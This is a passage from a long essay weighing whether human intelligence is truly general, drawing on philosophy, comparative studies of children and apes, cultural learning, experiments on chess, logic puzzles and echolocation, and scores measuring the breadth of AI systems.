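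So the argument depends on its software half, and the evidence for that half is mostly the history of science. That history is impressive, but it covers only what people have managed to explain. What counts as a human explanation is also loosely defined. The review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* on the website Fourmilab says that people can explain everything either by persisting or by building the necessary tools, and it lists "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among those tools. If those descendants count, humans could be universal explainers even if no human ever understood the explanations.

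### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about making AI safe, also thinks that a mind either has general intelligence or doesn't. To have it, he says, a mind must be able to build a mental model of any system that mathematics can describe, an ability he links to Turing-completeness. It must also be able to plan with any such model, including one it has just invented. He argues that people can do both because they can group details into larger units. A chess player can think about a strategy instead of forty separate moves, and an economist can think about a market instead of a million traders. People can also use paper to work with systems too large to hold in their heads.

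This matters to Ruthenis because, if general intelligence is all or nothing, an AI might change abruptly when it becomes generally intelligent, and safety methods that worked before might stop working.

One commenter on Ruthenis's argument objected that general-purpose computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and that programmers have since combined them with many kinds of planning methods without any sudden leap in ability. Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite and that the planning method is the hard part. This is reasonable, but it removes most of the support he had drawn from Turing. The sharp line in the mathematics separates systems that can run any program from systems that can't, and a computer from the 1950s is on the same side of it as a person. We can't tell from the mathematics whether there is another sharp line between the minds of good planners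 and bad ones. Another commenter accepted that universality might be all or nothing but expected the skills behind it to improve gradually, in which case crossing the line might not change much.

### Thoughts that people cannot think

An older tradition in philosophy holds that some truths may be permanently out of our reach. In the 1970s Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people have some idea how to approach, from mysteries, which remain as baffling as ever. A rat can learn many mazes, but never one that requires turning at every prime-numbered junction, because it cannot form the idea of a prime number. Chomsky sees no reason why humans, who are also animals, should be free of such limits.

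In a 1989 paper on consciousness, Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. He argued that humans are closed to whatever connects the brain with conscious experience. We can introspect experience and observe the brain, but neither method gives us access to both. Scientists do form concepts of things they can't observe, such as electrons, but McGinn expected that reasoning from observations of the brain would lead only to more physical concepts. This last step is doubtful because nobody has a complete list of the ways people form concepts.

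Turing's example of the clerk doesn't count against McGinn's view. If someone had the missing theory and wrote it down as rules, the clerk could follow them and get all the predictions right without understanding any of the theory. Deutsch's view does conflict with McGinn's, because it is a claim about understanding.

The computer scientist Yampolskiy tried to prove in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that humans are not general intelligences. He published the paper again in 2021 as *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*. He defines an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so a single task that some machine can learn and no human can would prove his claim. His candidates include three tasks that AI systems had done by 2020: estimating what people's faces look like from recordings of their voices, recovering passwords from the sound of typing,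 and telling from a photograph of the back of the eye whether someone smokes.

Yampolskiy's proof has two weaknesses. He cites what the machines achieved but no attempts to teach people the same skills. His definition is also too strict for any machine to meet, because Putnam's argument implies that no program can learn everything that other programs can. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could avoid such limits by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, but that AI would still be a program, so if humans fail his test, every AI will too. He does not think danger depends on passing it, since he writes that an AI only needs to be superior to humans "in a few strategic domains".

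### Could anyone find a blind spot?

Nobody could test the strictest form of LeCun's claim that people cannot notice their own blind spots, because a blind spot with no noticeable effect would leave the world looking just as it does now. A blind spot that matters, though, should have effects that people can notice.

If human intelligence were only one specialised kind among many, Ruthenis would expect to see animals such as octopuses succeed repeatedly by methods that no human could understand. Animals do have abilities that we lack, but biologists can generally work out what an animal is doing and why it succeeds. This is some evidence against large blind spots in human understanding, but not a lot, because minds less capable than ours are probably easier to understand than more capable ones.

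Machines offer a better test. Doctors had looked at photographs of the retina for generations before researchers reported in 2018 that a neural network could use them to predict a patient's sex, age and smoking status. People had missed this information without knowing it, but it was within their comprehension. They thought of the task, checked the answers and understood what the network had achieved, even though they could not do the task by eye.

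Yampolskiy proposes estimating how fast an average person learns a given task and showing that even 120 years would not be enough. That could show that people learn too slowly to master the task, which is a real limit, but not that they could never understand it. Stronger evidence for LeCun's claim would be a machine that kept making correct predictions by a method that nobody could explain, even after years of work and with help from other machines. One such case would prove little, since someone might explain it the following year. If many such cases accumulated and remained unexplained, his claim would look much more plausible.

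The argument from Turing machines shows that a patient person with enough paper can carry out any procedure that someone has written down. It doesn't show whether people could have discovered the procedure. The Decoder reported in 2026 that LeCun has since endorsed a saying he credits to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". A clerk following a complete rulebook isn't using intelligence in that sense, because the clerk always knows what to do next. Hassabis gave better evidence that people can make discoveries in the same reply to LeCun, where he marvelled that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

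## Comparing humans with other animals

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans with other animals in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page of the online companion to their book. Their comparison is a more precise version of Hassabis's point about hunter-gatherers who went on to build the Boeing 747. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive far below the surface of the sea. Neither can do what the other does, but people have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Our ancestors never needed to do either and rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so evolution cannot have given us instincts for building aircraft or submarines.

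Something else must explain these achievements. Humans also outdo chimpanzees at algebra, law and music, and it would be a strange coincidence if each advantage had its own cause. A simpler explanation is that one ability, or a small set of them, helps in all these fields.

Yudkowsky and Soares think generality comes in degrees. The chess program Deep Blue could not even play draughts. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, was more general, because a variant of its algorithm broke records in chess and played Atari video games very well. But it still could not fetch milk from a shop. Humans are far more general than either program, though Yudkowsky and Soares agree that we are not universal.

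They judge generality by how much a mind can learn rather than how much it already knows. In their example, two people move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, one at a time. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps even design a street plan for another town. In their view, humans learn more like Beth than mice do.

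Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. They can say roughly that a more general mind copes with a wider range of environments, but not how to count those environments. (Legg and Hutter's formula does count them, but the result depends on the choice of reference machine.) So the argument works for clear cases, such as humans and fruit flies, but doesn't measure how far apart humans and chimpanzees are.

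I think a bigger weakness is that it draws a conclusion about individual minds from the achievements of millions of people over many centuries. For nearly all of our species' roughly 300,000 years, people had neither aircraft nor submarines, although their brains were much like ours. Researchers can compare minds more directly by giving the same problems to individual people and individual apes.

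### The same tests for toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, in close contact with people. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts is larger, or choosing a tool that works. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

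The researchers wanted to choose between two explanations of human abilities. Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes, and perhaps a larger brain remembers more, learns faster, plans further ahead and does everything else better too. In that case, children should beat apes by a similar margin on both kinds of problem. Alternatively, children may have special skills for learning from other people and use those skills to acquire most other human abilities. Two-year-olds should then be ahead only on the social problems, because they have not yet had time to learn much.

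| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical problems** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward after it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social problems** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
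| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

The tie between children and chimpanzees on physical problems is evidence against the view that humans have a large general advantage. A two-year-old's brain is already more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. If the extra tissue improved every kind of memory and reasoning, the children should have outperformed the chimpanzees on tests of memory and reasoning about objects. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that their results gave no support to the general explanation.

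However, each average depends heavily on one task. Without the stick task, which gave each participant only one attempt, the children's physical average would rise to about 73% and the chimpanzees' would fall to about 67%. Without the demonstration task, which had three trials, the children's lead on social problems would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. The stick task was one of four about cause and effect, and the children did better than the chimpanzees on the other three. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged this and offered another interpretation, that humans specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

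Guessing makes differences on the physical problems look smaller, too. If a reward is under one of two cups, a child who knows the answer 40% of the time and otherwise guesses will be right 70% of the time. An ape who knows it 20% of the time and otherwise guesses will be right 60% of the time. The child knows the answer twice as often but scores only ten points higher. Participants could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. Guessing can make a real difference harder to detect, though it can't turn it into an exact tie.

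### How much does the tie show?

An obvious objection is that the children were two years old, while the chimpanzees were ten on average. Herrmann and colleagues chose two-year-olds to test children before school could affect them, but humans have done little of their learning by that age. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At age two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical problems. By age four, the children were ahead, while the apes were still performing at the level of two-year-olds. On social problems, the children were already ahead at age two, and their lead had grown by age four.

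If generality is the ability to learn, what happens between the ages of two and four matters more than the tie at two. But it does not explain why children pull ahead. They may be better at every kind of learning, or they may be unusually good at learning from adults. Their social lead comes first, which fits the second explanation a little better.

Another reply is that the tests may be too crude to detect differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to get results largely comparable to those of apes, which have much larger brains. In 2020, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported a similar result for birds whose brains weigh about 15 grams. Brain size may matter less than people assume, but other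 comparisons have found great apes clearly ahead of monkeys, so similar scores on these tests are weak evidence that two species are equally capable.

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, defend a new form of the all-purpose explanation. They argue that humans can store more information and pass more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning, and that this is enough to explain all our other advantages. In one experiment they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only children learned the third. Cantlon and Piantadosi would say that the third stage is harder because it requires keeping more in mind, and that no special social skill is involved.

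A small increase in capacity can also create a new kind of ability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the pattern ABAB. An animal has to remember at least four items to recognise it, so one that can remember only three will never notice the pattern, however much time it spends looking.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also point out that researchers have proposed many "silver bullets", including language, imitation, reasoning about minds and reasoning about relations, and that each explains its own area best. For example, a special skill for grammar would not help much with toolmaking. This is a good objection to most such theories, but it is weaker against the cultural theory, because someone good at learning from other people can learn both grammar and toolmaking.

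### General ability in other species

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that many animals probably have some general ability, although people often assume that only humans do and that animals run on instinct. Some animal behaviour does look cleverer than it is. For example, if someone interrupts a digging wasp while it is measuring a hole for its larva, the wasp has to restart the whole routine.

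The best evidence comes from mice. Mice that do well at one task, such as finding their way through a maze, tend to do well at others, such as telling smells apart. A single factor, like the *g* factor in people, typically accounts for 30% to 40% of the differences between mice. Mice that score high on this factor are also better at working out the meaning of a new object by elimination, and training a mouse's working memory raises its score. The results for chimpanzees are mixed. When Herrmann's team reanalysed their data in 2010, they found no general factor in the chimpanzees, but they found none in the children either, although hundreds of studies have found one in humans. In 2014, Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to 99 other chimpanzees and found one.

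To study why one species is more capable than another, researchers compare species averages, because differences between individual mice cannot explain differences between species. In one study, researchers compared 62 primate species on how often they invent new behaviour, learn from others, use tools, extract hidden food and deceive their companions. Species that did more of one tended to do more of the others, and a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation. Species with bigger brains scored higher on this factor.

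Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that such a factor is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". A species could score well because it has many separate skills that happened to evolve together. Burkart and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because separate skills need little brain tissue and each species should need a different set of them. They also concede that most primate studies are small, and that studies mixing individuals from several species have generally not found a common factor.

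More recently, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reported a general factor in pigeons. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) reported one in dogs, but cautioned that it is only a statistical construct until further tests show what it measures.

If this research is right, humans have much more of a general ability that mice and monkeys also have, and did not cross a line from pure instinct to general intelligence. That would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that generality comes in degrees. It would also make it harder to dismiss general ability as something people imagine in themselves.

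### What people learn from one another

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks we overestimate the role of individual brains in human intelligence. He argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine, 2023). In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that most inventions come from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, and that large, well-connected groups produce more of all three.

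An experiment that Muthukrishna and colleagues published in 2014 illustrates the idea. Over ten rounds, each group of volunteers learned to use image-editing software from the previous group, then taught the next. Skill rose from round to round when each learner could study the work of five predecessors, but not when each had only one.

Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* describes what can happen to capable people who lack local knowledge. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, on their way back from the first European crossing of the continent from south to north. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there comfortably, gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. After relations broke down, the explorers gathered and ground nardoo themselves. They ate several pounds of it a day and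 grew steadily weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers probably skipped steps that the Yandruwandha used to make it safe. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Wills was a trained surveyor, and nothing suggests that the Yandruwandha had better brains than he did, but they had a recipe. People could follow it without knowing about vitamins, just as Turing's clerk can follow instructions without understanding the numbers on the paper.

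Chollet takes this idea furthest. In the essay that prompted MIRI's reply, he wrote that human intelligence is largely "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", and that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He cited children who grew up without human company and never learned to speak normally. Such cases are rare, and they are hard to interpret because the children had also suffered severe neglect.

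Yudkowsky replied that a brain can need something to develop properly without getting its abilities from that thing. The visual cortex doesn't develop properly in a child who grows up in darkness, but this doesn't mean that light contains the instructions for seeing. Children have always grown up around other people, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop normally without them. He also pointed out that a group doesn't always succeed just because it is large. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with advice from four chess masters.

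Kasparov had learned from centuries of chess books, so his victory doesn't show what a brain can do without culture. But human culture has much less effect on animals without human brains. The apes in Herrmann's study grew up around people, and other researchers have raised chimpanzees in their homes and taught them signs, but none of these apes learned algebra. Culture makes such a difference to humans because we can absorb it, and our ability to absorb recipes, grammar and geometry alike is itself a kind of generality.

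### A brain, a person with tools, or a civilisation

How general humans seem depends on whether we judge an unaided brain, a person with an education and tools, or a whole civilisation.

Without culture, a human can do little. A two-and-a-half-year-old who has had some help from parents is about as good with objects as a chimpanzee, and worse at using a stick. The child's intelligence is hardly general if judged by what the child can already do, but it is very general if judged by what the child could learn, which includes how to hunt in the Arctic or practice tax law.

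An educated person with tools can do far more, but still only some of what humans can do. A tax lawyer, for example, could not survive long in the Arctic. The lawyer and the hunter could each have learned the other's work, but neither has time to learn everything. The sailing student mentioned earlier has this level of generality.

A civilisation is much more general than any of its members. It can fly, dive, cure infections and photograph distant galaxies, and it keeps what it learns when its members die. Yudkowsky notes that someone from 1517 would not recognise the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. Their brain would be much like ours, so the difference is what people have learned since. But a baby from 1517 raised today could presumably become an engineer, while a baby chimpanzee could not.

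Much of the disagreement about human generality arises because some writers judge a person without tools and others judge a whole civilisation. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen loses to chess software, but this judges a person without a computer. Human civilisation plays superb chess, because it built the software. Yudkowsky and Soares are judging a civilisation when they say that humans dive deeper than whales, since a person without equipment can't dive nearly as deep as a whale.

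A fair comparison looks at humans and apes under the same conditions. Unaided two-year-olds and apes are close on physical problems, but the children learn faster after that age. Adults with tools and teachers are far ahead of apes with the same help, and human civilisation has no ape equivalent. The gap therefore ranges from small to enormous, but wherever it is large, it depends on our ability to learn things evolution did not specifically prepare us for.

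People can also judge an AI with or without its tools. Chollet wrote "We are our tools" to suggest that a better brain alone would change little. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could have its tools built in and exchange information with them continuously, whereas people have to use theirs with their eyes and fingers.

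## Experiments on what people can and cannot learn

Goldfeder and colleagues write that people adapt admirably, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". They say that at many tasks outside that range, people cannot reach a high level however much they practise. Experiments on learning can test this claim. Psychologists have removed the familiar features of a task, checked whether skill in one field carries over to another, and trained people in abilities that their ancestors almost never used.

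### A video game without familiar cues

In 2018, people still learned new video games far faster than learning programs did. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of that speed comes from what players already know. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions that each hid or changed one kind of cue but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version without being told the goal.

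| Version of the game | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look like something else, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
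| Plain blocks replace the objects, among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The people who gave up would probably have taken longer than those who stayed, so the 20-minute figure may be too low.

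These results support Goldfeder and colleagues' view that human learning depends on assumptions about the world. Players struggled most when they couldn't assume that distinct objects are worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike. Babies have some notion of an object by two months and group similar things by about five months, so evolution may well have prepared us to make both assumptions. But these assumptions are as useful in a kitchen or a chemistry laboratory as in hunting or gathering, and a learner that relies on them can still learn a great deal.

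The researchers also tested a program that learns by trial and error and has a built-in incentive to explore. It could not handle the full game, so they gave it a smaller one. Forty people finished the smaller game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 keyboard inputs. Another forty, who played it with unfamiliar graphics, needed about 6,500. The program needed about 4 million inputs for either version. In further tests, it did no worse when the researchers hid what the objects were, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its convolutional neural network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity. Their averages for the program include only runs in which it succeeded.

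The strange graphics barely affected the program because it had little knowledge to lose, so this doesn't show that it was the more general learner. At the smaller game's input rate, 20 minutes of play is roughly 60,000 inputs. People without their usual visual cues therefore still needed far fewer inputs than the program, and on a harder game. They still had some advantages, because things fell downwards and the left arrow moved the character left. When the researchers reversed gravity and scrambled the keys as well, the researchers themselves could hardly finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

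One small experiment produced a blind spot of the kind LeCun describes. Thirty people played a game that showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space. They all assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players could not have known what they had missed, though a hint would presumably have made them look.

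### Skills that stay in one field

An experiment on memory suggests that practising chess does not improve a general ability that people also use for mathematics. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from real games and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner did on real positions.

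So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only about five items, but a master can store a familiar group of four or five pieces as one item. Random positions contain few such groups. The study had only three players, and its result for random positions needs a small correction. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined later studies and found that experts keep a moderate advantage even with random material, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

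Chess players and musicians are, on average, more intelligent than other people, which has led some researchers to claim that chess or music lessons make children more intelligent. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of chess, music and memory training in children. They found small to moderate benefits, which were smaller in better-designed studies. A good design includes a comparison group that does another engaging activity, because children may improve simply from the extra attention or from expecting to improve.

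*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) summarises 14 meta-analyses of cognitive training, including video games, which covered 21,968 people. Training improved closely related skills. The average gain on loosely related ones, such as performance on an intelligence test after memory training, was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. This gain fell to zero when Gobet and Sala counted only studies with active comparison groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Only three chess samples had such groups. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions*, a review of nine studies, reports slightly more encouraging results. Some of the games improved schoolwork, but most of the gains were in the skills that the games trained.

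This evidence gives some support to Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that a system with finite energy has to divide it among tasks. A chess player who wants to speak Chinese has to study Chinese, and years of chess will not help much. But the player can learn Chinese, and a mind that needs separate practice for each subject can still learn a very wide range of them. The studies also tested fairly short courses in a few activities, and did not cover reading or arithmetic, which people use to learn almost everything else at school.

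### A logic puzzle and the search for cheaters

Researchers have also asked whether people reason well only about problems that mattered to their ancestors. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason invented a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show A, K, 4 and 7. People must decide which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other."

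The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't matter, since the rule allows a consonant behind an even number. Only five of the first 128 students got this right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, and almost half chose A and 4.

People do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most realize they need to check the beer drinker's age and what the 16-year-old is drinking, although the logic is the same. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. The correct choice made up 19% of answers for abstract rules, 29% for rules about everyday facts, and 64% for rules about what people may or must do. These figures leave out everyone who gave an unusual answer, so they are somewhat too high. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* puts the usual success rate on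 the standard puzzle at about 10%.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explained the difference by evolution. They argued that our ancestors depended on exchanging favours and so evolved a specialised ability to detect cheats, people who take a benefit without doing what was required in return. In an experiment that Cosmides published in 1989, a chief called Big Kiku offers food to men who get a tattoo on their face. About 71% of participants chose the right cards. She then reversed the rule, so that any man who received the food had to get a tattoo. Now 75% chose the cards that could expose Big Kiku as a cheat, although the other two were the logically correct choice. They seemed to be looking for cheating instead of applying the rule. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, people's success with social rules comes from a narrow ability and is little evidence of how well they reason in general.

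Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, proposed a simpler explanation. The instructions had asked directly whether Big Kiku got away with cheating, so participants may just have answered that question. Checking for cheats is then an easy sorting task, and people should do equally well with any other category. The researchers gave 100 Italian students cards describing online orders or vehicles. When the students had to look for orders that someone had paid for but not received, a possible case of cheating, 68% chose correctly. When they had to look for an arbitrary category, 91% chose correctly for food that was not Italian and 73% for gliders.

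In a second experiment, 120 students read about a trade of potatoes for corn. When asked about cheating, between 33% and 43% chose the two cards that could reveal it, compared with at most 10% when asked which people had made an exchange. A built-in cheat detector should have responded to the trade in both cases. Sperber and Girotto say only that the card puzzle cannot test Cosmides's theory, not that the theory is wrong. Sperber and others had also raised success on ordinary factual rules above 50% by changing the story around them, so people can solve the puzzle even when it doesn't involve cheating.

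Whatever the reason, most educated adults fail an abstract puzzle with a short, simple solution, which counts against the idea that people can apply logic to any subject as soon as they meet it. But the puzzle measures people's first attempt, not what they can learn. Explaining why the 7 matters takes about a minute, and anyone who understands the explanation can solve the puzzle with other letters and numbers.

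### Learning to echolocate

Goldfeder and colleagues write that many animals can echolocate but humans cannot do it well. Bats find their way in the dark by making sounds and listening to the echoes. Some blind people do the same by clicking with their mouths.

Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, tested whether ordinary people could learn to echolocate by clicking. They trained 14 sighted and 12 blind people, aged 21 to 79, in 20 sessions over ten weeks. None had more than slight experience of echolocation, and those with any sight wore blindfolds. In one task, participants clicked at two discs, one above the other, and said which was larger. They began at 54% correct, little better than guessing, and reached 79%. In a harder task about an object's orientation, where guessing would give 25%, they improved from 38% to 69%. They also learned to find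 their way through virtual mazes by sound. By the 14th session, their average time had fallen from 119 seconds to 48, and the share of mazes they completed had risen from 62% to 94%.

The participants also tried the disc task without clicking and stayed at chance throughout the ten weeks, so they probably had not learned some other trick, such as using background noise. Older people improved as much as younger ones, and the skills carried over to new mazes. Three months later, all the blind participants said they got around better than before. Still, the groups were small, and three blind experts who had echolocated daily for more than ten years did better on the discs, scoring 91% from further away.

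In *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019) tested eight experienced blind echolocators. They could detect a movement of about 3 cm in a disc half a metre away, and of 7 cm in one a metre and a half away, roughly 5% of the distance. In *Size Constancy in Bat Biosonar?*, three trained bats could detect differences of 4.2 cm on average, or 2%, in the distance of simulated objects about two metres away. On this measure, these people were only two or three times worse than the bats. Bats are much further ahead at fine detail, and early experiments described in *Biosonar resolving power* found that bats could distinguish holes whose depths differed by 0.6 to 1 millimetre.

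Thaler and colleagues attribute the bats' finer resolution to their calls, which contain much higher frequencies than a human click. People cannot learn to make or hear those sounds. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that bats are better at echolocation, but the example gives little support to their argument about adaptation. A 70-year-old can learn a useful amount of echolocation in ten weeks, even though hardly anyone uses the skill and it evolved in other animals.

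### Are people bad at chess?

Chess is the example LeCun and his co-authors use most often. "We suck," LeCun said of human chess in the interview that The Decoder reported. Playing well involves searching a tree of possible moves and replies, and people lack the speed and memory to search much of it. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Magnus Carlsen is "not objectively good at chess" and only seems good compared with other humans.

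The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, gives a rough idea of the gap. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882 in 2014, the highest any person has reached. Lists of chess programs put the strongest at around 3,600. With a gap of 718 points, the formula gives Carlsen 0.016 points per game, or about three draws and 97 losses in a hundred games.

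That result is approximate, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and the programs earned theirs against other programs, so the two scales may not line up. He would lose heavily in any case, scoring almost 3% if the true gap were 100 points smaller and just under 1% if it were 100 points larger.

But a rating only compares players with one another, so it cannot show that someone is objectively bad. A weak club player rated 1,400 is about 1,480 points below Carlsen's peak, twice as far as Carlsen is below the programs. Carlsen was once a beginner too, so he has already improved by more than the gap that remains. He also searched far fewer positions and played far fewer games than the programs. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, while a person can consider a few at most. AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo, taught itself chess by playing tens of millions of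 games against itself, more than anyone could play in a lifetime. If intelligence is the efficient learning of new skills, as Chollet defines it, chess is one of the better arguments for human intelligence.

LeCun also draws on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find intellectually demanding, such as chess and calculus, proved fairly easy for computers, while seeing, walking and handling objects proved very hard. LeCun says robots still cannot do what any cat can. The usual explanation is that animals' perception and movement improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so they feel effortless to us even though they require an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and our brains do it slowly.

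The paradox is good evidence that human abilities are uneven, and that our sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what is difficult for a machine. It doesn't show that people can learn only what evolution prepared them for, since people play chess and do calculus. Earlier research had found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players. Chase and Simon describe how masters get around the brain's slowness: after years of practice, they *see* good moves they once had to work out. They have turned part of the problem into visual recognition, which human brains do very well.

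Hassabis granted that Carlsen's play may not be strictly optimal, because he has finite memory and limited time to decide. He was more impressed that people had invented chess. This is a fair reply to anyone who judges human intelligence by match results, since a program can beat Carlsen without being able to think of a new game. It is weaker evidence that human learning is unlimited, because people designed chess for people, and a game that nobody could learn would never have become popular. The games and sciences we have invented are therefore a biased sample of possible tasks, and we should expect to be reasonably good at them.

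### Which tasks did people evolve for?

Chess players use vision and echolocators use hearing, both ancient abilities, so a defender of Goldfeder and colleagues could say that neither skill goes beyond the range that evolution set. But if using an old ability in a new way keeps a task within the range, then the range also includes flying aircraft and proving theorems, because every human skill uses some part of the brain and every part of the brain evolved. The claim then no longer conflicts with the view that humans are general learners. For it to conflict, Goldfeder and colleagues would have to specify in advance which tasks people will fail to learn. The video game with scrambled graphics, gravity and controls comes closest to such a task, and even there people could learn, though extremely slowly.

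How much each experiment matters depends on the meaning of "general". If it means being able to learn every computable task, we already knew that people fail at some, and successes on other tasks couldn't prove that they can learn them all. Chess and echolocation do show that people can learn tasks well beyond what our ancestors did. If the standard is an educated adult, a machine could meet it and still get the card puzzle wrong, as many educated adults do. If "general" means having a broader range than other animals, the comparison with bats favors people, who can learn chess and some echolocation, while bats are better at echolocation but have not learned chess.

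## Tests of how broad present AI systems are

Researchers test AI systems for specific gaps, much as they test people with a scrambled video game or a four-card reasoning task, but they also want to know how broad a system is overall. Some test a long list of abilities, some set puzzles that the system has never seen, and others study how scores on many tests correlate. These methods measure different things, so a system can look narrow on one and very broad on another.

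### Ten areas of ability

Hendrycks and colleagues based their AGI score on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of intelligence tests. Many of the tasks behind the score are easy for people, such as recalling what they discussed yesterday or hearing which of two notes is higher.

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
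|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Developers work around the missing memory by giving a model a lot of text to reread each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think this one is too expensive and unreliable for work that takes weeks.

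These scores are out of date, and the 57% that people quote describes a model more than a year old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the same table in November.

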